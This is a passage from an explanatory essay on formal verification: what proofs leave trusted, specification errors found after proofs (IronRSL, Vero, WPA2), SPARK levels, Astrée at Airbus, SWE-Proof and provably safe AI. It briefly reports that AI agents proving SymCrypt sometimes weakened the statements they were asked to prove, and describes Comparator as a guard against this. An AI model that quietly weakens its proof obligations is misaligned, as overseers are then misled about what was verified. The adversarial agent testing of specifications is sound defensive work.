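Joining proofs therefore shortens the list of things to trust, but it doesn't always reduce the amount of text to read. In the vote-counting example, a joined proof would remove the compiler and the 600-line language semantics from that list. It would add a definition of the processor's instructions, and the hand-written RISC-V model in Sail has 5,000 lines. The club would have to read more than six times as much, unless it trusted that others had checked the RISC-V model, which would be sensible because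 so many projects share it.

Other teams save work by trusting more components. NASA uses the Copilot language to write monitors, which are programs that watch a vehicle for dangerous conditions. Copilot compiles these monitors to C, and *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that verifies the C code. Each time the compiler runs, the tool translates the monitor and the resulting C code into logical formulas, then uses automatic solvers to show that both behave in the same way. This avoids having to prove the compiler itself correct, but people have to trust the two translations, the solvers and a model of LLVM, the intermediate language into which the tool first compiles the C.

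The project took just under a year, whereas Scott and colleagues say verified compilers such as CompCert took several people several years. The tool also found bugs in Copilot. For example, the generated C gave the sign of zero as 1, while Copilot's definition gave 0.

Their thermostat example also shows how much a proof of this kind can leave unchecked. Without comments, the monitor has 14 lines and the C code, which they tidied for publication, has 18. The monitor converts a sensor reading from 0 to 255 into a temperature between −50 and 100 degrees. If the real sensor started at −40, the proof would still succeed and the heating would switch on at the wrong temperature. The theorem also doesn't cover the code that supplies the reading and defines the functions that turn the heating on and off.

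### Tools that list axioms and compare statements

Software can do some of this counting. Lean's #print axioms command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used indirectly through lemmas. Ordinary Lean proofs depend on at most three standard axioms. If a proof has a gap marked with the placeholder "sorry", the list includes an axiom called sorryAx. Another axiom appears if the proof relies on running compiled code, which adds Lean's compiler to the trusted surface. Rocq has a similar command, Print Assumptions.

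Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* gives a recent example of what such a list leaves out. Binder is a Linux driver that passes messages between programs. The company proved in Lean that, for any input, Binder's code for decoding messages returns either a valid object or an error and never crashes. The proof has no gaps and depends on one extra axiom, about the Rust function that gives the size of a type in memory.

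An axiom report would list that axiom, but it wouldn't mention Charon and Aeneas, the two tools that translate the Rust code into Lean. A mistake in either could mean that the theorem is about different code. Runtime Verification also had to use a substitute for part of the code because Aeneas does not yet support unions, which store different types of data in the same place. None of this is an axiom in Lean, so only someone who knows how the project works would count it.

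Authors can also turn an axiom into a condition of the theorem. If the vote counter's definition of "valid" required that the file not change during the count, the axiom would no longer appear in the report, but the theorem would still depend on the same assumption.

An axiom report also doesn't show whether the theorem is the one somebody asked for. The AI agents that worked on SymCrypt sometimes weakened the statement they had to prove, and a weakened statement can still have a clean report. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, guards against this. A person first writes a file with the approved statements but no proofs, and whoever writes the proofs submits a second file. Comparator checks that the statements in both files are the same, that the proofs use only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts them. It builds the submitted file in isolation because a Lean file can run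 code while Lean processes it, and a malicious file could otherwise interfere with the check.

The comparison has to include the definitions the statement depends on. Otherwise, a submission could keep the vote counter's three lines and redefine "winner" to always return the first candidate. The approved file also has to specify the exact program, or the author could submit a valid proof about a different one.

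Neither tool reports how many definitions a reader has to understand, and neither can check whether those definitions are right. If the approved file has the wrong numbering rule in "valid", Comparator will accept a proof that keeps the mistake and reject one that corrects it.

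## Errors found in specifications after the proof was finished

Mistakes like the wrong numbering rule in the vote counter's definition of "valid" sometimes go unnoticed until long after the proof is complete. Researchers have looked for such mistakes in distributed systems, a collection of translated libraries and the protocol that protects Wi-Fi networks. Only some of the kinds of error they found are likely to become more common as specifications get longer.

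### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems. Verdi and IronFleet's replicated server, IronRSL, both run copies of a program on several machines. The third, Chapar, is a key-value store that guarantees causal consistency, so anyone who can see the effect of an update can also see the update.

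The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, guessed what might be missing or wrong, and tested their guesses. They built a tool that duplicates and reorders network packets and makes disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also tried bugs already known from unverified systems. After more than eight months, they had 16 bugs:

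| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting code | 11 | Verdi's server crashes if a client's request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronRSL may carry out the same request twice |

The "shim layer" connects the verified program to the network and the disk, and mostly has no proof of its own. The bug in the build tool was serious because IronFleet's download included a prover that couldn't start, and together the two faults made every program pass verification, even one that asserted something false.

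The count of two specification bugs depends on what counts as a specification. Fonseca and colleagues include assumptions about the environment in their definition, and all 11 bugs in the connecting code came from a mismatch with such an assumption. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. Its developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties they stated. The theorem was therefore true, but it did not apply to the network Chapar used. Developers could fix this mismatch by changing either the code or the assumption, and changing the assumption would change the specification.

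### Carrying out a request twice

Suppose IronRSL runs a counter that stands at 7.

1. A client asks the server to add one. The counter goes up to 8 and the server sends a reply.
2. The network loses the reply, so the client sends the same request again.
3. The server recognises the request by its sequence number and repeats its earlier reply. The counter stays at 8.

A server without the check in step 3 would raise the counter to 9, although the client wanted to add only one. IronRSL's 85-line specification permits this too, because the single machine it describes may handle the same request more than once. In a bank's program, this could make a customer pay the same bill twice.

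Fonseca and colleagues confirmed the gap by changing seven lines of the implementation to turn off the check and showing that the program still passed verification. They also combined IronRSL's specification with the counter's and proved that a single operation could take the counter to any value.

IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification lacked this guarantee but disagreed that the gap was a bug. They said they had already known about it, that their understanding of linearizability (behaving like one machine) did not include the guarantee, and that the replicated program could check for repeated requests itself. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear.

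The developers knew about the gap, so a careful reader could have found it. But Fonseca and colleagues, who were looking for faults, say it was not obvious to them at first. None of the 85 lines is wrong. To find the gap, a reader has to know enough about networks to ask what happens when the same packet arrives twice, because the text doesn't prompt that question. The code offers a better clue, because anyone who reads it will come across the check for repeated requests and may wonder why the specification doesn't require it.

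The researchers turned this idea into a tool that disables parts of the code at random and reports which changes still pass verification. For three IronFleet functions, the tool took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that removed the check. A person still has to judge the results, because removing an optimisation also leaves a program correct.

The other specification bug was in a small example program that uses Chapar. One user uploads a photo and then writes a post that says "Uploaded". A second user reads the post and, if it says "Uploaded", reads the photo. The program should then check that the photo isn't empty, but it checked the post instead. The check ran only if the post said "Uploaded", so it could never fail, even with a store that lost every photo. Replacing "post" with "photo" fixed the bug.

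### Proving specifications false

AI agents can now search systematically for some specification errors. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether agents can write and verify whole libraries in Lean. It has 43 libraries and 2,705 specifications, each a separate statement about the code. Thirteen of the libraries are translated from existing formal projects, including a version of IronKV, and the other 30 from Python. AI agents drafted the translations and specifications, and people reviewed them.

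While preparing the benchmark, the team let agents respond to a specification by proving that it was wrong. They accepted three kinds of proof:

- The reference implementation, which the benchmark supplies as a correct program, does not satisfy the specification.
- No implementation can satisfy the specification.
- Several specifications contradict one another, although an implementation could satisfy each of them separately.

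After checking every such proof against the original source, the team had found 38 faulty specifications in nine of the libraries, and six contradictory groups.

| Fault | Specifications | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated definition or meaning | 18 | 3 |
| Missing condition | 17 | 6 |
| Mismatch with the reference implementation | 2 | 1 |
| Direct conflict with another specification | 1 | 1 |

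The direct conflict concerned Base64, which writes data as ordinary characters and uses "=" to fill up the end of a text. One specification required the program to accept "=" as padding. Another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character numbering, which includes "=". Each rule looks reasonable on its own, and human reviewers missed the conflict.

Three specifications in the translation of IronKV were missing a condition. They applied to any method of comparing keys, even one that always returns "less than". Under that method, a list that contains the same key twice is in strictly increasing order, so the claim that strictly increasing lists have no duplicates is false. The team added a condition that comparisons must follow the usual laws.

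Another seven faulty specifications were in a library for bitmasks, which are rows of ones and zeros. According to three, combining two masks gives a result as long as the first. This is false if the second is shorter, and similar specifications in the same library already required equal lengths. The other four involved the number of ones in a mask. The program stores this number in 64 bits, so it returns to zero at 2⁶⁴, and a mask with more ones can seem to have fewer.

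The first attempt to repair these four was also wrong. It compared the counts as whole numbers of unlimited size, but the program's counts would have returned to zero before the comparison. A second AI agent rejected this repair, and the team instead required every count to fit in 64 bits. They then proved that the reference implementation satisfied all seven corrected specifications. The original statements were false, but the error had no practical effect because a mask long enough to cause the problem would take up more than two billion gigabytes.

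The errors in the ten specifications from IronKV and the bitmask library had only three causes, so the 38 findings have at most 31 separate causes. The true number is probably lower, because 16 of the mistranslations were in a single library for Huffman coding, a compression method, and one wrong definition can affect every statement that uses it.

Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 faults and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If the two had searched independently, a standard estimate would put the total at about 40 (33 × 30 ÷ 25), so they would have missed about two. But the agents could only find specifications that demand too much. A specification that demands too little is true of the reference implementation and easy to satisfy, so neither agent could prove it faulty. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't establish that specifications are correct or complete.

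An ordinary correctness proof would also have exposed these faults, because nobody can prove a false statement about the reference implementation. The seL4 team changed its abstract specification after its proof exposed problems in this way. The errors in Vero are therefore typical of specifications before a proof, while the two that Fonseca and colleagues found are typical of the errors that remain after one.

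### A true theorem about Wi-Fi

WPA2 protects most home Wi-Fi networks. It is part of a standard of more than 3,000 pages from the IEEE, an engineering organisation. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router agree on a new key by exchanging four messages, a process called the four-way handshake. The laptop then encrypts each message it sends with that key and the next value of a counter. If it uses the same value twice with the same key, an attacker may be able to read messages.

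In 2005, researchers proved that the handshake keeps the new key secret. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) points out that the encryption method also had a security proof, but that nobody had proved the two secure together.

The fault lay in how parts of the standard worked together. The standard required the laptop to install the key and set the counter to zero when it received the third handshake message. Because messages can get lost, the standard also allowed the router to resend that message. A laptop that received it twice installed the same key twice, which reset the counter to zero and made the laptop reuse old values. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could cause this deliberately, and called it a key-reinstallation attack, or KRACK. The attacker never learns the key from the handshake, so the 2005 theorem is still true.

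Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the 2005 model, any one of which would have hidden the attack:

- The model left out the properties of the encryption method, so reusing a counter value had no consequences.
- It included only a counter for the group key, which protects broadcasts to all devices on the network, and assumed that this counter always increases. That is not true of every device that follows the standard.
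- It treated the handshake as a fixed sequence of steps, without the repetitions that can reset a counter.

The verification company Galois replied in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* that the attack did not invalidate the earlier proofs, because this behaviour was deliberately left out of them. Galois also thought that, as far as anyone knew, the models matched the standard, but the second simplification on Cremers and colleagues' list contradicts that. Galois is right, though, that the theorem meant something narrower than many people assumed. It criticises researchers for writing "we have proved this protocol secure" when they have proved something more specific.

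Cremers and colleagues built a more detailed model, with repeated messages, a power-saving mode and an attacker who learns a key whenever a device reuses a counter value. They proved, in about 70 lemmas, that two changes to the standard are enough to keep the keys secret. A device must not reset the counter of a key it is already using, and it must delete the group key before going to sleep.

Earlier repairs had failed, as in the bitmask library. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017 and the IEEE adopted a slightly different one, but in 2018 the two researchers found attacks that bypassed both. Even the 2020 analysis does not settle whether a device can still reinstall an old group key, which could let an attacker replay old broadcasts.

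### Kinds of error

These errors include false statements, missing conditions, statements that are trivially satisfied and omitted parts of the environment. A specification can promise too much if it omits a condition on inputs, or too little if it omits one on results. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes, makes a similar distinction between promising too much and too little.

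| Kind of error | Example | Effect on a proof about a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Rejecting "=" in Base64 | The proof fails |
| Missing condition on inputs | Combining bitmasks of different lengths | The proof fails |
| Missing condition on results | Carrying out a request twice in IronRSL | The proof succeeds |
| Statement satisfied trivially | Checking the post instead of the photo | The proof succeeds |
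| Omitted part of the environment | Leaving encryption out of the WPA2 model | The proof succeeds, but may not apply to the real system |

A false statement can survive a proof if the program contains the same error, as happened twice in HACL∗, or if nobody runs the proof, as with the ML-KEM specification in libcrux. Otherwise, proofs remove errors of the first two kinds, so auditors of a verified system should concentrate on the other three.

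### Whether errors increase with length

A longer specification has more places for false statements and missing conditions on inputs. Contradictions could increase faster, because the number of pairs of statements grows roughly with the square of the number of statements. The library with the Base64 conflict has 119 specifications, which form 7,021 pairs.

Vero's results don't show a clear pattern, however. Ye and colleagues name five of the libraries with faults and say enough about them to give minimum counts:

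| Library | Specifications | Faulty, at least | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flocq, floating-point arithmetic | 203 | 2 | 1% |
| Huffman coding | 127 | 16 | 13% |
| Bitmasks | 124 | 7 | 6% |
| Verdict, certificate checking | 119 | 1 | 1% |
| IronKV | 22 | 3 | 14% |

The largest of the five libraries has one of the lowest shares, and the smallest has the highest. Five are too few to establish a trend, especially when several faults can have one cause. But these figures suggest that the quality of a few shared definitions matters more than the number of statements.

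Missing conditions on results are at least as much a problem in short specifications as in long ones, because leaving out a requirement makes a specification shorter. The sorting specification that accepts an empty list is missing one line. IronRSL's specification would have to be longer to forbid repeated requests, since it would need to identify each request and record which ones the server had handled.

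One wrong word can make a statement trivially satisfied, so this error can occur in a specification of any length, though it is probably easier to spot in a short one. Omissions of details about the environment depend more on how much surrounds the program than on how much the author writes. The WPA2 model left out so much because it simplified part of a very long standard.

Counting errors per line would be misleading even if we had the figures, because an author could lower the rate of false statements by deleting difficult requirements, which would make the specification worse.

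### How rare the errors are

The studies don't give an error rate per line of specification. Fonseca and colleagues give sizes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines for the verified systems, but these are the sizes of the code, not of the specifications. Vero counts statements rather than lines, and its totals exclude some translations that the team audited but did not bring up to release standard. Neither study can show how many errors remain.

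The studies also don't compare reading a specification with reading the same system's code. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that the verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. To test the third premise, that a shorter text is easier to audit, researchers could plant the same misunderstanding in a specification and its code, then give one group of reviewers the specification and another the code for the same amount of time.

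Defenders of verification can reply that confirmed faults in verified parts remain rare. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for errors in how the three verified systems implemented their distributed protocols and found none. In a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 such errors among 555 bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, but the lack of protocol errors in the verified systems is still impressive.

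A verified component fails only if the program has an error and the specification or verifier has a matching one. IronRSL's specification, for example, allowed repeated requests, but its programmers had included a check for them anyway, so no client was affected.

This protection is weaker when the author of the code works only from the specification. One library in Vero assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference implementation uses a fast algorithm written in 409 lines. Three of the four agent configurations that Ye and colleagues tested replaced it with a 164-line program that tries every assignment, and proved that their version met all 19 specifications. With 20 workers and 20 jobs, this program would be about as slow as the one that sorts 20 numbers by trying every ordering.

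## Proving a few safety properties instead of full correctness

The slow worker-assignment program in Vero met all 19 of its specifications because none of them required it to be fast. Many teams deliberately prove only that a few bad things never happen, instead of specifying everything a program must do. These properties are short, and the same text often applies to every program in a language.

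### Properties that fit any program

Four common ones are:

- Array bounds: whenever the program is about to read or write a[i], 0 ≤ i < length(a).
- No crash: the program never divides by zero, follows an invalid pointer or makes any other error on a fixed list.
- Termination: every run ends after a finite number of steps.
- Secrecy: if two runs differ only in their secret inputs, outsiders observe the same thing in both.

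Strictly speaking, only the first two are safety properties, because a finite part of one run is enough to show that a program violates them. No finite part of a run shows that a program will never stop, and a breach of secrecy shows up only when we compare two runs.

The array property covers every access in the program, so its text is the same for a program with ten accesses as for one with ten million, though the proof gets longer. A reader also needs the shared definition of the language, which specifies what counts as an access or an error.

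Proving the array property would have ruled out Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL disclosed in 2014. The flaw let anyone send a server a short message with a stated length of up to 64 kilobytes. The server then copied that many bytes of its memory into the reply, sometimes including passwords and keys. A reviewer could have asked for the array property without knowing anything about the feature that contained the flaw.

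However, a program that stops immediately satisfies all four properties. The proof about Linux's Binder driver has a similar gap, since a decoder that returned an error for every message would also never crash.

Secrecy also depends partly on the particular program. Someone has to list which inputs are secret and who counts as an outsider, as in the access policy behind seL4's confidentiality theorem. That list grows with the program's interface. Many programs also need exceptions. A login page, for example, has to reveal whether a password was right, so two runs with different stored passwords can look different to an outsider. The designers have to write down exactly what the page may reveal, and a reviewer has to judge whether that is acceptable.

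### The five SPARK levels

SPARK, the subset of Ada designed for proof, has a five-level scale that runs from almost no specification to a complete one. AdaCore, which makes the SPARK tools, developed the scale with the defence and aerospace company Thales. AdaCore's *New Guidance for Adoption of SPARK* (2017) explains that experiments on existing Ada projects showed that teams could adopt verification in stages. The table applies the five levels to an invented insulin pump.

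| Level | What the team establishes | For the pump | What people typically write besides code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code is valid SPARK | The tools can analyse all of it | Nothing |
| Bronze | Variables have values before use, and data flows correctly | The dose routine changes only the dose | Lists of the data each routine reads and changes |
| Silver | No run-time errors | No division by zero, and the dose stays in its declared range | Ranges, preconditions and some loop invariants |
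| Gold | Key properties | At most 10 units in any hour | Contracts for those properties, and more invariants |
| Platinum | Full functional correctness | Every dose is the one the prescribed formula gives | Complete contracts, models of data and lemmas |

According to SoS-VO's slides *Levels of Software Assurance in SPARK* (2017), each level builds on the ones below it. At the top two levels, people also write "ghost code", which exists only for the proof. A reviewer has to read the ghost code that defines the specification's terms but can skip the rest, as with other annotations.

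Up to Silver, the reviewer has little to read that is specific to the program. The tools prove an internal routine's precondition wherever the program calls it, so the reviewer needs to read only the preconditions at the program's outer boundary. The reviewer also has to check the declared ranges, because the pump would still reach Silver if its largest dose were mistyped as 1,000 units instead of 10.

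At Gold, the wording needs more care. If "any hour" means an hour by the clock, the pump may deliver 10 units at 8:59 and another 10 at 9:01, but if it means any 60 minutes, the second dose is forbidden. A pump that read its sensor and then always set the dose to zero could pass every level except Platinum, even though it would endanger a diabetic patient.

AdaCore's *New SPARK Adoption Guidance Published* recommends the Bronze level for as much code as possible and the Silver level for critical software, such as programs that need aircraft or railway certification. Teams can mix levels within one program. NVIDIA's *Unit Verification*, part of the company's published development process, has a rule for code that reuses a generic component with a higher level than its own.

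Which properties to prove at Gold depends on the product. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, a paper on the work behind the levels, includes a case study in which the team proved that the code followed a safety automaton, a diagram of permitted states and the steps between them. For the pump, such a diagram could rule out going from "alarm" to "deliver" without passing through "confirmed by user".

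### Astrée on Airbus software

The best-known industrial use of a generic property is Airbus's work with Astrée, which researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing in 2001. Astrée analyses C programs that don't use recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and reports every place where a run-time error might happen. Users don't have to write a specification. Souyris and Delmas's *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* quotes a definition that treats the absence of run-time errors as an "implicit specification". It covers violations of the C standard, operations whose result is undefined on the target machine, and breaches of the project's programming rules.

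For each variable, Astrée computes a set that contains every value the variable can take, and possibly others. In the simplest case the set is an interval. If the interval for x is 0 to 10, Astrée raises an alarm at 1/x because the interval contains 0. Since the sets leave out no possible value, Astrée misses no errors of the types it covers. However, it also raises false alarms, for example when the rest of the program guarantees that x is never 0 at that point. An engineer has to examine every alarm, so the method is practical only if there are few false ones.

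École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 the tool proved the Airbus A340's primary flight control software free of run-time errors. The flight software had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC.

Souyris and Delmas, engineers at Airbus, describe a larger control program with about 200,000 lines and more than 10,000 global variables. Each analysis took about six hours. The first produced 467 alarms, and adjusting general settings reduced them to 327. Many of the remaining alarms came from one routine that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. In the example they examined, each entry was more than 1 above the last, so the difference was never zero. But Astrée had merged all positions into one case, and the resulting interval for the difference included zero. The engineers added a hint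 that made Astrée treat each position separately, which left 11 alarms. They eventually removed all the false alarms.

At least one of the 11 was genuine. A constant was too large for its variable's type, and the C standard leaves the result to the compiler. Most compilers would do what the programmer intended, so the fault was minor.

Astrée checks hints like the one about the table, so a wrong hint can't hide an error. It can't check users' assumptions about the environment, such as the range of an input or the longest possible flight, so these are part of the trusted surface. If a sensor produces a value outside the stated range during a flight, the proof doesn't cover that flight.

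Souyris and Delmas stress that a proof of this kind is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe".

*Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) reports that Airbus had since extended its use of the tool to programs of up to 650,000 lines at the highest level of criticality, though it hadn't yet claimed certification credit for this. It did claim credit for proofs of functional properties, but only on small C programs.

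By 2018 Astrée was part of a process that Airbus was introducing on all new avionics software projects. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues) explains that engineers in this process also write a formal contract for each routine, then check the routine against it by proof or testing. Airbus therefore uses the generic property alongside functional specifications rather than in place of them.

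Extending Astrée to programs with several threads took longer. ANR, the French research funding agency, reports that after four years the extension, AstréeA, could analyse a 1.6-million-line Airbus program, but with many alarms. AbsInt now sells Astrée, and its description of the product in *Software Integrity for Safety-Critical Applications* (Kästner, 2025) lists data races and deadlocks among the errors Astrée detects but gives no alarm counts.

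Astrée analyzes C source code, so whether its results hold for the compiled program depends on the compiler. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* reports that, since the CompCert compiler's qualification for ATR aircraft, proofs about source code can replace some tests of the compiled program.

### One repair with four specifications

A team can also specify a program's results but leave out its surroundings. *SWE-Proof* illustrates this with a one-line repair to Django, a framework for building websites. When a program deletes an object, Django removes its row from the database and should then clear the object's identifier in memory. A shortcut for simple objects left the identifier in place, and the repair clears it.

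The benchmark has four specifications of this repair, one of them in structured English. The other three go to different verifiers:

| Verifier | What the specification covers | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Velvet, a language inside Lean | One object's identifier and the number of deletions reported | 3.5 seconds |
| Lean | The identifiers of all objects in the job, and the number reported | 7.8 seconds |
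| Nagini, a verifier for Python | One object, the database connection and a possible refusal by the database | 19.9 seconds |

The Velvet specification requires the identifier to end up empty and the routine to return the number it was given. The Nagini specification allows only one deletion request, which must be for the right row, and requires the identifier to stay unchanged if the database refuses the request. A program that cleared the identifier first and didn't restore it after a refusal would satisfy the Velvet specification, but it would leave a row in the database that the program treated as deleted.

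SWE-Proof concludes that verification time depends on how much of the surroundings a specification models. The evidence for this is weak, because the specifications it compares were also checked by different verifiers. Across all 500 issues in the main benchmark, verification took an average of 6.0 seconds in Velvet, 10.5 in Lean and 25.8 in Nagini, which is the same order and roughly the same proportions as for this one repair. A fair test would specify the repair with and without the database in the same verifier.

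The fuller specification was harder to get right. An earlier version accepted two wrong programs, both of which read the database's own records of past deletions. One ignored the result of its deletion request and returned the number from those records instead. In reality, reading the records takes an additional query, which the shortcut exists to avoid, but in the model programs could read them without one. The Velvet specification can't have this fault because it contains no database to read.

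The researchers corrected the specification by removing all permission to read those records. An AI agent then wrote 20 programs designed to get past it. Nagini rejected 18 and couldn't process one. The last one passed, but it was another correct repair and also passed Django's own tests. The researchers also placed a false statement at the point where the correct program returns, and confirmed that verification failed. This showed that programs weren't passing merely because the specification's preconditions contradicted one another.

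The specification for a small repair can be longer than the repair itself. Half of the repairs in the main benchmark add four lines or fewer, but the Nagini files contain on average 28.8 lines of specification for 21.1 lines of executable code. In a second benchmark, the repairs are about ten times as long, yet the specifications cover slightly fewer routines per issue (1.22 compared with 1.41). Most of the extra lines don't affect the behaviour that the tests check, so the specifications don't cover them.

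Leaving things out is also the most common mistake when AI systems write the specification. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications from the issue alone, 56% passed the benchmark's audit. About 42% failed because they covered too little of the required behaviour, although most were correct about the routines they did cover. A reviewer who read only such a specification might find nothing wrong with it.

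### AI systems that act in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for proving safety properties of AI systems that act outside a computer. In this framework, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently capable or risky systems to be responsible for showing that those systems are safe.

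The specification can be very short. For a factory robot, it might be "the arm is never moving when it touches a person". The proof also needs an assumption about how fast people move. Suppose the arm starts to brake when somebody comes within 1.2 metres, takes half a second to stop, and travels at most 0.2 metres in that time. If the model limits people to 1.6 metres per second, they cover at most 0.8 metres before the arm stops, so the property holds. But somebody running at 3 metres per second reaches the arm within 0.4 seconds, while it is still moving. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this case because the model assumes nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres per second.

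A full model would need to include sensors, motors, floors and much else, and could be far longer than the robot's software. A reviewer who read only the one-line property would miss the assumption about running. The WPA2 proof went wrong in this way, even though a network protocol is much easier to model than a factory.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be inexact. It can include uncertainty, and the guarantee can then be a limit on the probability of harm. They argue that such guarantees are plausibly feasible and that systems with them could remain competitive.

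Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even if they did, a prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to collect.

This objection is strongest against detailed models. A cautious model needs much less science, since we don't need a theory of muscles to assume that people move at no more than 10 metres per second. But the arm would then have to brake whenever somebody came within about 5.2 metres, so in a busy factory it would hardly ever run. For some dangers, we don't even know a cautious limit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biological models some proposals need would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

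In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds, and compares this with the rules for selling drugs. The comparison supports the proposal less than it seems to, because drug companies get their figures largely from trials on people and not from proofs about a model of the body.

Supporters of provable safety have also replied that AI systems are getting better at mathematics, so past difficulties are a poor guide. For software they have largely been right, since AI agents wrote most of the proofs for SymCrypt. But the correctness theorem for a cryptographic library only has to model a programming language and a processor, which people designed and can define. Getting better at proofs doesn't supply facts about the physical world, such as how fast people run. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours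 using AI to produce verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

### When the short property is enough

A reviewer who reads only a generic property can rule out a whole class of faults without learning what the program is for. When the program changes, even if the code doubles in size, the reviewer can rerun the tool and has to check only changes in the assumptions, such as new input ranges. But the reviewer doesn't learn whether the program does its job.

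How much this matters depends on the damage a program could do while satisfying the property. A web browser's image decoder is a nuisance if it shows a blank square, but if it writes outside its memory, an attacker could take over the computer. Memory safety prevents most of the serious failures, and a full specification of the image format would be long and add little protection. With the insulin pump, the main danger is a wrong dose, so somebody has to read the formula.

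## Executable reference models and declarative specifications compared

A specification that covers what a program computes, and not only whether it crashes, can take two forms. A declarative specification states conditions that a correct result has to meet, like the two conditions on sorting. An executable reference model is a simple program that computes a correct result, like the slow, obviously correct program that De Moura recommends. Developers can run the model and compare its output with the real program's.

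### The integer square root in both styles

The integer square root of n is the largest whole number whose square is no more than n, so for 10 it is 3. The declarative specification has two conditions on the result r:

- r² ≤ n
- (r + 1)² > n

An executable model can count upwards:

1. Start with r = 0.
2. While (r + 1)² ≤ n, add 1 to r.
3. Return r.

The two are about the same length. For n = 10¹² the model takes a million steps, so a real program would use a faster method. Sireum's *Generating Test Cases from Implementations* uses a binary search, which keeps one number that is small enough and one that is too large, and repeatedly tests their midpoint. Starting from 0 and n + 1, it needs about 40 steps.

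The model is easier to test, because anyone can enter 10 and see whether 3 comes out. The conditions can only check an answer that somebody else supplies. The two styles also invite different mistakes:

| Mistake | Style | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Testing r² ≤ n in the loop | Executable | Returns 4 for 10, so the first test reveals it |
| Leaving out the second condition | Declarative | 0 is a correct answer for every n |
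| Writing ≥ instead of > | Declarative | Both 2 and 3 are correct answers for 9 |
| Writing r² < n | Declarative | 9 has no correct answer |

A proof about a correct program would fail in the last case, but it would succeed in the two cases above it.

Neither version mentions negative numbers. If n is −4, no r meets the first condition, so no program can satisfy the declarative specification until someone adds the requirement that n ≥ 0. A course exercise from LaBRI, a French computer science laboratory, includes this requirement. The model returns 0 for −4, although nobody chose that answer. A developer who compared a program with the model might then change a program that sensibly reported an error so that it returned 0.

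### An argument from 1989

Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, summarises four objections that Hayes and Jones had raised to executable specifications three years earlier:

- A language in which every specification can run has less expressive power, and running a specification requires details of an algorithm that users never asked for.
- Proving a general property establishes more than running individual tests.
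- A model may return one particular result where users would accept several, and programmers may copy its algorithm.
- It is easier to prove a program correct against an abstract specification than against a model with different data structures.

Fuchs replied that incorrect software was a more serious problem than limited expressive power, and that users can judge a specification much better if they can watch it run. He also translated Hayes and Jones's examples into an executable logic language with almost no change to their structure.

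One example is the greatest common divisor of I and J, the largest number that divides both. Fuchs's version tries numbers one after another. To make the search stop, he limited it to numbers up to I, reasoning that no number has a divisor larger than itself. That is true of positive numbers, but every number divides 0. If 0 counts as a natural number, the greatest common divisor of 0 and 5 is 5, and Fuchs's version stops at 0 without finding it. It works if the inputs are swapped. This example supports Hayes and Jones's first objection, since he added the limit only to make the specification run. It also supports Fuchs, because a few tests would expose the fault.

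### Eight specifications of a banking algorithm

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *Comparative Study of Eight Formal Specifications of the Message Authenticator Algorithm* (2018), in which Garavel and Marsso compared every formal specification of the algorithm that they knew of. The Message Authenticator Algorithm (MAA) combines a 64-bit secret key with a message to produce a 32-bit code. Banks used it from 1987 to 2001 to check that nobody had altered a payment message.

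| Version | Can it run? | Lines | Handwritten C it needs | Total ÷ 213 lines of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDM, 1990 | No | 275 | – | 1.3 |
| Z, 1991 | No | 608 | – | 2.9 |
| LOTOS, 1991 | No | 438 | – | 2.1 |
| LOTOS, 1992 | Yes | 641 | 63 | 3.3 |
| LNT, 2016 | Yes | 543 | About 63 | 2.8 |
| REC, 2017 | Yes | 1,575 | – | 7.4 |
| LOTOS, 2017 | Yes | 266 | 157 | 2.0 |
| LNT, 2017 | Yes | 268 | 136 | 1.9 |

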